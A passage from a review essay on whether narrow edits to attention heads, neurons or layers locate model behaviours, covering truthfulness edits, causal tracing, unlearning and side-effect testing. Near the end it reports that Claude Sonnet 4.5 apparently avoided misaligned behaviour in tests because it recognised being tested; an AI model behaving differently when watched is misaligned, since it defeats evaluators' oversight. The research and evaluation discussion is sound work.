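2. They gave each layer an edit with two trainable parts, *a* and *b*. The edit adds (*a* · *o*)*Wb* to the residual stream, where *o* is the combined output of the layer's heads and *W* is the matrix that writes this output into the stream. So *b* sets the edit's direction, and *a* sets its strength afresh for each token.
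3. They set *b* to zero for every head outside the set under test.
4. They trained both parts with IPO, an alignment objective that makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one, up to a set margin.

The trained edit worked about as well at the selected heads as one that could use every head in the model. It often worked just as well at the same random heads where the standard edit had failed.

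Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing the single head worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If these 24 are typical, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430 (calculated).

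Suppose the behaviour was located in a single head, and editing that head always worked. If editing also works on a fifth of all other heads, an edit is only about five times as likely to succeed on the right head as on a randomly chosen wrong one. If someone picked a head at random and edited it successfully, the chance that it was the right one would be roughly 1 in 200 (calculated).

The "single-head" edits write through one head but may draw on information from the others, because the published procedure restricts *b* to one head and lets *a* read all 32 heads in the layer. The edits at the selected heads can also read all 32, so the comparison is still fair. Location does seem to make some difference, since edits at 19 of the 24 heads did not match the edit to the whole model, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which locations work better.

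### Why the selected heads looked special

The standard edit and the selection rule use the same information. A probe does well at a head whose activations differ clearly between truthful and untruthful answers, and the edit's direction is the difference between the averages of those activations. Wang and Veitch point out that this difference may be mostly noise at a head with low probe accuracy.

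The estimated direction can be much less accurate at heads where probes perform poorly. Suppose a head's output consists of 128 independent, equally variable numbers, and a researcher estimates the direction from the difference between the averages of 1,000 examples of each kind. The estimate has a cosine of about 0.96 with the true difference (1 means identical directions) if the best possible probe at that head is right 80% of the time, but only about 0.44 if it is right 55% of the time (both cosines are calculated). The standard edit therefore pushes many random heads in largely the wrong direction. Its failure there shows that this edit works badly at those heads, but a better edit might still succeed.

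Under the trained edit, the selected heads kept an advantage only on multiple-choice questions, and it was small. These questions measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of the answers it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

How much the result refutes depends on what "resides" means. If it means only that editing those heads can change the behaviour, the successful edit trivially proves it. But the edit alone doesn't show that "resides" is true in a stronger sense, that the heads are necessary or are the only place where such an edit works. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs the stronger claim, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the behaviour unnoticed.

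### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

The same gap had already appeared in research on editing facts. ROME, a 2022 method, changes a fact by altering the weights of one feed-forward layer. Its developers used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to choose the layer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embedding of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

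Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured an edit's success as

(probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

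Part of the explanation is that there was little for tracing to predict. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. For these problems, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing problem closely imitated tracing, with noise added to the subject.

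Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer may then override what other layers have written to the residual stream. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact without helping to choose where to edit.

Later work mostly agrees. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up on further models that reached the same conclusion, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing is sensitive to wording. Tracing placed the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt described the tower.

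*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in blanks. Across layers, tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. The 0.98 is compatible with the −0.13 because it compares layers, while the −0.13 compares facts at one layer. Tracing might identify a good general region for editing without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

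Two other papers found some benefit from choosing layers. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to the last three layers of Gemma3 succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. Scores on a finer test of generalisation were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% respectively. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that when a model receives many edits in succession, a layer chosen by an algorithm works better than the fixed layer that ROME uses. Both results show that some layers are worse than others, but beating one default is much easier than beating random layers.

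### Eight heads for arithmetic

The best recent case for selected heads over random ones comes from Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*. Models often get a maths problem wrong when a prompt asks for the answer without any working. The method steers a few heads so that the model works the answer out anyway:

1. For each head, compute the average activation on problems the model answered correctly, minus the average on problems it got wrong.
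2. Estimate how much a push in this direction would favour the first words of correct answers (often "To", as in "To find the total") over those of wrong ones.
3. Choose a band of late layers, and steer the eight heads in it with the highest estimates.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.8% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark correctly without steering and 45.0% with the selected heads steered. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. The choice of heads and the choice of direction therefore both seem to matter.

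The difference between selected and random heads is about 20 problems. If the two runs used separate samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 percentage points (calculated), nearly as large as the difference. The comparison is probably more precise, because both runs used the same problems. The gain from steering is also uncertain, since it is 2.8 points in the paper's main results, from 42.4% to 45.2%.

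The random heads were also at a disadvantage because Dutta and colleagues tuned the steering strength for the selected heads and reused it for the random ones. The same strength produces a larger push at some heads than at others, and the selection score favours those heads, so the random heads probably received a weaker push too. Dutta and colleagues did equalise the total push when they compared bands of layers.

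Steering has a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, where it raised accuracy from 65.0% to 83.7%. Steering only the highest-ranked head raised accuracy to 75.1%. One head can therefore produce over half of the gain, but other heads might do the same. Wang and Veitch found several single heads that worked about equally well, and *COMPASS* tests random heads only on MATH-500.

The two papers agree about probing. When Dutta and colleagues steered the heads with the highest probe accuracy, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 23.6%. Their own score finds better heads to steer, as expected, because it predicts how steering a head will change the output. That is useful for steering, but it is a weaker finding than the paper's subtitle, "Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models", suggests, because a head that can make the model begin with "To" may start the reasoning without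 doing any of it.

### Few or many components for unlearning

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) try to remove dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a model. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations between the two, one part of the network at a time. A part scores highly if inserting the harmless activation makes the hazardous answer less likely and inserting the hazardous activation makes it more likely. They then change weights only in the high-scoring parts.

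To test the selection, Das and Roy applied the same intervention to random sets with the same number of parts. In three models, small and medium-sized selected sets generally caused much larger falls in accuracy on hazardous questions than the random sets did. In several cases, the gap narrowed as the sets grew. Das and Roy show this in a chart and define a p-value for the comparison, but report no p-values.

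Their other measurements help explain the narrowing. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of parts accounted for about 58% of the total measured effect, and the top 40% for about 79%. By calculation, random sets of those sizes would account for 20% and 40% on average. The top-ranked sets' advantage over random ones therefore falls from nearly threefold to about twofold, and it must disappear once the set includes every part.

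Forgetting also levels off as the method changes more weights. Accuracy on hazardous questions started at 62.1% and fell to 53.7% when the method could change 0.1% of the weights in its selected parts, to 41.2% with 1%, and to 38.8% with 5%. Guessing would give 25%. Once a selected set has produced most of the forgetting the method can achieve, a larger random set can match it.

The random sets had the same number of components as the selected sets, but they weren't matched by layer. In Qwen3-8B, the largest effects were in the middle and later layers, so some of the selected sets' advantage might come from those layers rather than from the specific components chosen within them. A comparison with random sets drawn from the same layers would settle this. Das and Roy also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that the weights a method links to a piece of knowledge are not necessarily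 the only ones that can be changed to remove it.

### Twenty neurons for one fact

In the COMPASS comparison, random heads may have done badly because the edit did not suit them. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by training a new edit for each set of neurons. To change a fact, such as the host city of the next Olympic Games, the method scores each neuron by its activation multiplied by how strongly its output favours the old answer. It then selects about 20 neurons and trains a change to the pattern each one writes into the residual stream.

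Pan and colleagues then repeated the same training procedure with random neurons in place of the selected ones. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer to the original question and to one that used another name for the subject.

| Model | Original question: selected | Original question: random | Other name: selected | Other name: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
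| LLaMA-2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| LLaMA-3 | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 79.0% |

On the original question, random neurons did nearly as well as the selected ones in two of the three models. A researcher who tested only LLaMA-3 and only that question would have concluded that location made no difference. With the other names, the gap was 11 to 30 percentage points, far more than the margins of error, which were at most 2.5 points.

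This is good evidence that the selected neurons are better places to edit, but that could be simply because they are more active. A neuron writes its pattern in proportion to its activation, so a change to the pattern must be 100 times as large at a neuron with an activation of 0.01 as at one with an activation of 1 to have the same immediate effect. The selection score favours active neurons, while many random neurons may be almost inactive on the question. Comparing the selected neurons with random neurons that have equally high activations would show whether anything else about the selected ones matters.

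The choice of layer may also explain some of the gap. When Pan and colleagues restricted the selection to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the edit worked with other names 73.7% of the time, almost exactly the same as with random neurons. In layer 20, it worked 87.3% of the time. The unrestricted method mostly selects neurons in the higher layers.

The paper also reports a test of ROME without its localisation step. Success on the original question fell only from 99.2% to 96.2% in GPT-J and by similar amounts in the other models, much as Hase and colleagues would predict. ROME changes a whole weight matrix with tens of millions of entries, while the neuron method changes around 100,000 weights.

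### What could reconcile the results

| Comparison | Size of the set | Edit at the random components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Veitch, standard edit | 16 heads | Same recipe, not trained | Selected heads much better |
| Wang and Veitch, best edit | 16 heads | Trained for each set | Random heads often as good |
| Dutta and colleagues | 8 heads | Same recipe, strength tuned for the selected heads | Selected heads better, 45.0% against 41.1% |
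| Das and Roy | Varied | Same procedure and settings | Selected parts better in small sets |
| Pan and colleagues | About 20 neurons | Trained for each set | Selected neurons better, especially with other names |

Whether researchers fit the edit to each location explains much of the disagreement. When Wang and Veitch did so, changing little else, the selected heads lost most of their advantage. The same might happen in *COMPASS* if Dutta and colleagues trained an edit at the random heads, or just tuned its strength there, but nobody has tested this.

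Training can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues trained their edits too. But their training can change only what a neuron writes, and the neuron's existing activation determines when the edit acts. The edit that Wang and Veitch used also learns when to act, by reading the whole layer. It may therefore succeed at a head that carries no useful information, whereas an edit at an inactive neuron has almost no effect. This explanation fits both results but is untested.

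Training strength matters most for small sets. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times as high for a single head as for all heads, having found that smaller sets benefited from larger steps. Das and Roy describe a single, low learning rate and 100 training steps, which would typically move a weight by at most about 0.0005 in that stage (calculated). With such small changes, a small set can have a large effect only if its weights are well placed. Stronger training might let small random sets catch up, but it could also do more damage elsewhere.

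The number of components has less consistent effects. A large random set is likely to include some useful parts, which is why the gap in the unlearning study narrows. But a small set that works doesn't prove that its location is special, since single heads far from the top of the probe ranking were enough for the truthfulness edit.

The difference between selected and random components also depends on the test. Nearly every edit passes an easy test, such as repeating the question used for training, so harder tests are better at showing whether there is a difference. Location might also affect how easily someone can undo an edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesised that edits are more robust in the layers where a model looks up a fact than in those where it extracts the answer, because editing only the extraction layers might leave the knowledge available by another route.

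Even if editing the selected components worked clearly better than editing random ones, with the best edit used at each location, this would not prove that the behaviour resides in the selected components. They might just be unusually easy places to override it. Checking this directly requires a model in which researchers already know where the knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) provides one by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data. It also explains why a second attribution method cannot replace such a model: agreement between two methods does not show that either is correct. Researchers could use the model to compare the best edit at the known location with the best edit elsewhere. If both worked equally well, a successful edit would not be evidence of where the knowledge is stored, even when that location is known.

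## What can still be claimed for a narrow intervention?

A narrow intervention is a change that supposedly alters one behaviour of a network through a few components and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. Papers call such edits "surgical", "targeted" or "localised". These words can stand for four different claims:

- The edit is small: it changes few components.
- The components are special: changing them affects the behaviour more than changing comparable components would.
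- The effect is confined: the target behaviour changes and other behaviour doesn't.
- The role is stable: the components do the same job in other contexts.

If heads can easily pass a selection rule by chance, an edit to the selected heads is still small, because its size is the number of heads it changes. Its effect may also still be confined, because researchers measure that on the model's outputs, however they chose the heads. But passing the rule is no longer evidence that the heads are special, and that claim now needs a matched comparison on fresh prompts. Passing the rule was never evidence that the heads have a stable role, which researchers have to test in other contexts.

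A small edit can have broad effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on general tests. They call such heads universal and exclude them when looking for heads that serve one ability.

Removing the five heads chosen for maths lowered the score on the GSM8K maths problems by 41 points and on the general tests by only 1 point. It also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so the heads matter for more than one style of question. This is good evidence that a small edit had a fairly confined effect. The evidence that the heads are special is less direct, because the main comparison is with heads found by a slower search, not with random ones. However, two of the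 five heads account for 35 of the 41 points, and earlier work had found that these two attend to the two numbers in a sum.

### Five heads that matter for copying

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives strong evidence that the heads are special, since they beat every random draw, but weak evidence that their effect is confined. In the task, GPT-2 small reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right word, in nats, so losing one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

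On prompts not used for selection, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The word's probability therefore fell by about a third for a selected head and 3% for a random one (calculated from the averages).

Removing the selected heads also made the right answers to simple sums less likely, by about 0.273 nats (calculated). That leaves an excess of 0.139 nats for copying, and 7.8% of random draws had an excess at least as large. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also reports a single larger run, planned in advance, with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the excess shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random draws matched or exceeded it.

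In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the excess was 0.492 nats, more than in any of the 1,000 random draws. So the method can find heads that matter more for copying than for sums, but it has not clearly done so in GPT-2.

The sums are a poor test of side effects because neither model gets any of them right. Accuracy starts at zero and cannot fall, so measuring only accuracy would have shown no harm to arithmetic whatever the heads did. Log-probabilities do change, but GPT-2 gives the right answers a typical probability of about 0.06% (calculated), so making them slightly less likely hardly counts as damage to an ability. A task that the model usually, but not always, gets right would be more informative.

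Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models on six tasks that every model could do better than chance. For each task, they selected the attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Removing these sets usually did more damage than removing random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks. But removing another task's set did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with the other.

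For sets of individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points, so their effects were much more confined. But these sets included only about 4% of the neurons that ranked highly on a typical prompt, so they are a poor description of how the model does the task.

The results for heads and blocks look less favourable than those of Bair and colleagues, probably because a feed-forward block is a large part of a layer and serves many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani also kept the widely shared components that Bair and colleagues filtered out.

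### What a test of side effects has to cover

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) identifies three parts to the claim that an edit's effect is confined to its target. The edited model should keep its general abilities, such as fluent writing. It should also keep properties closely related to the target. For example, a model edited to refuse dangerous requests should still answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Finally, the edited model should keep these related properties when the prompts change, which the paper found earlier work had hardly tested.

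Side effects also appear only on prompts that allow them, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out. A maths test won't reveal that an edit has made a model more flattering. One overall score isn't enough either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects, and the ranking of steering methods changed depending on which side effect was measured.

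Researchers can test in one experiment whether an edit outperforms random edits and whether its effect is confined to the target behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The steering directions moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the random ones hardly moved it. Random sets of heads could be matched in the same way to test whether the selected heads change the target behaviour more for the same disruption.

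No set of test prompts can prove that a behaviour is gone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves this for tests that follow a fixed procedure and look only at a model's answers. Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps, and three neurons can create a narrow spike inside a gap where the old behaviour survives. In the paper's example, tests on a grid of 40,401 inputs showed no trace of the behaviour, but it survived in a band 0.0006 wide.

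The same construction could hide a side effect. This matters little to someone who wants to know how the model behaves on typical prompts, but a great deal if an attacker will search for that side effect. Uddin and colleagues can prove that a skill is absent throughout a region of inputs, but so far only for small networks and skills with an exact definition.

### Selective heads whose outputs do not transfer

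A head can matter for one kind of task without containing anything recognisable as the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads that matter for one of six families of prompts (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates, clock times and facts). Quirke scored each head by the damage to the target family minus the largest damage to any other family, then selected the top five heads. Across the 18 combinations of three models and six families, Quirke judged the result cleanly selective in 13, selective with wider damage in two and not selective in three.

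The rule is easy to pass by chance. If removing a head affected all six families by unrelated amounts of the same typical size, the target family would be harmed most one time in six. About 131 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B would then have a positive score, more than enough to fill a top five (calculated). Quirke found that the selected sets were extreme compared with random sets in every case checked, but this is reassuring only if the comparison uses prompts that were not used for selection.

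An intervention described as "cleanly selective" can also do considerable damage elsewhere. Removing the date heads in Llama lowered log-probability by 1.206 nats on dates and by 0.721 on the worst-affected other family. An effect that looks confined in log-probabilities can also look general when measured by the model's answers. In Qwen, removing the five arithmetic heads lowered log-probability by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 elsewhere, but when Quirke counted wrong answers, the removal had spoiled 10% of the arithmetic answers and 17.5% of those in the worst-affected control family.

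Quirke then tested whether the heads carry the computation itself. Suppose a head's output tells the model to add. Copying that output from a question about adding hours into one about subtracting hours should push the model towards the answer that addition would give. There were four controls:

- The two prompts ask for the same computation in different contexts. A similar change here means that the copied output carries the context and not the operation.
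- The two prompts have the same answer but need different computations. A similar change here means that it carries the answer.
- The prompt receives its own activations back, which should change nothing.
- The prompt receives a random change of the same size.

The top clock-time head in Qwen seemed a good candidate. Removing it damaged the answers, and restoring its output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke copied its output from an addition question into a subtraction question, the addition answer gained 1.209 nats, but the gain was larger, at 1.338 nats, in the control with the same computation. Wrong answers in impossible formats also became more likely, so the copied output apparently carried the general context of the source prompt. The head is in the first layer, so it can draw on little more than the prompt's individual words and their positions.

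Restoration at the prompt worked well for eight heads and sets, but all eight failed the transfer test. For example, restoring the top date head in Mistral repaired all of the damage, but copying its output to another prompt changed the score by only 0.001 nats.

These failures do not prove that the heads carry no computation. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involve a computation, with 25 prompts per family. The tests covered only heads, so the instruction to add could be in the feed-forward blocks or spread over many components.

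The method may also be unable to detect such an instruction when the prompt contains a different one. Adding a direction already known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. In a small model that Quirke trained for the purpose, a similar change overrode the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a suitable state to test.

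A failed transfer test doesn't matter to someone who only wants to switch the heads off, but it does count against calling them "the addition heads" and expecting them to control addition elsewhere. The direction of a head's effect can also depend on the task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), heads that pushed the model away from the right answer in a rule-following task did the same for capital cities, but one group of them had no clear effect on antonyms.

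### The same heads in ordinary text

Prompts built around one task can make an attention head look more specialised than it is. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. The team used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 to revisit heads that earlier studies had linked to particular tasks.

One attention head helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret", and the pieces of years, attending from "776" to "1". These three functions account for most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do. Removing it to disrupt line breaks would probably affect years and split words too, though they did not try this. A test for side effects would miss that damage if its text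 included neither years nor split words.

Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active was one. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether that is an answer, a sentiment label or the name of a speaker. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one broad function, but they are not sure.

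These heads were chosen by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. A survey of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B suggests that few heads perform only one operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted each head's attention by the operation it appeared to serve, leaving out tokens that receive a head's unused attention. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Attention is only a rough guide to a head's effect, and the figure depends on how one divides up the operations.

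### One claim, rewritten three times

In an invented example, researchers claim, "We surgically removed flattery from the model by switching off the 12 attention heads responsible for it." The model has 1,024 heads, and the share of flattering answers on fresh prompts fell from 40% to 15%. The claims the researchers can still make depend on which check is missing.

Researchers who don't know how many heads their rule selects by chance can still write: "Switching off these 12 heads reduced flattering answers from 40% to 15%. None of 200 random sets from the same layers had as large an effect, and our six other test scores changed by less than one point. Some of the 12 heads may contribute nothing."

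Researchers who have no matched comparison can still write, "Our rule selected 12 heads, compared with an average of 0.3 on shuffled labels. Switching off the 12 heads reduced flattering answers from 40% to 15% and changed our six other test scores by less than one point. Other heads in the same layers might have worked equally well."

Researchers who have not tested for side effects can still write, "Our rule selected 12 heads, compared with an average of 0.3 when the labels were shuffled. Switching off those 12 reduced flattering answers from 40% to 15%, a larger drop than for any of 200 random sets of heads from the same layers, but we do not know what else changed."

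The word "removed" is wrong in every version, because 15% of the answers are still flattering. Calling the 12 heads "responsible for it" would be too strong even if the researchers had done all three checks, since other heads might also produce flattery and these might do something else on other prompts.

### When a useful edit is enough

A practitioner might object that none of this matters if the edit works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer tries to fully explain a network's mechanisms and judges its methods by measurable tasks that stand in for a practical goal.

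Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) describe an edit that can be defended in this way in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*. They looked for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They tested each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and then tested every combination of up to three of those, which comes to 175. Like a quota rule, this search always returns a set, but they then measured the chosen set's effect on new problems. Removing the selected heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%.

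With 1,000 test problems, that gain is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.4 points on the same test, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Both calculations treat the two runs as separate samples. Nguyen and colleagues make no claim about what the heads compute, and for someone who uses SmolLM3 only for such problems, the measured gain is enough. Someone who also uses it for other work needs to test that work, because in the paper's mathematical model, the removal that helps one task harms another.

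For this kind of use, the most relevant comparison is with other ways to get the same result, because an edit can beat every random set of heads and still not be worth using. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, no steering method had a consistently better trade-off between effectiveness and side effects than putting an instruction in the prompt.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports conclusions about the prompts it was tested on. Expecting the same result elsewhere requires a further assumption. The practical defence of a narrow intervention is therefore strongest when the user will apply it to the same model, on similar prompts, and has already measured the side effects that matter for that use.

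The objection is weaker when researchers use an edit to measure something else. The DeepMind team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to show that the model represents being tested only in this direction. But if disturbing the activations can itself cause bad behaviour, some of the 8% could come from the edit, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

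A successful edit is also not enough for monitoring a behaviour, as discussed earlier, or for showing that a dangerous ability is gone. A model can score low on the test prompts while the ability survives elsewhere in the network, where a differently worded request could still trigger it.
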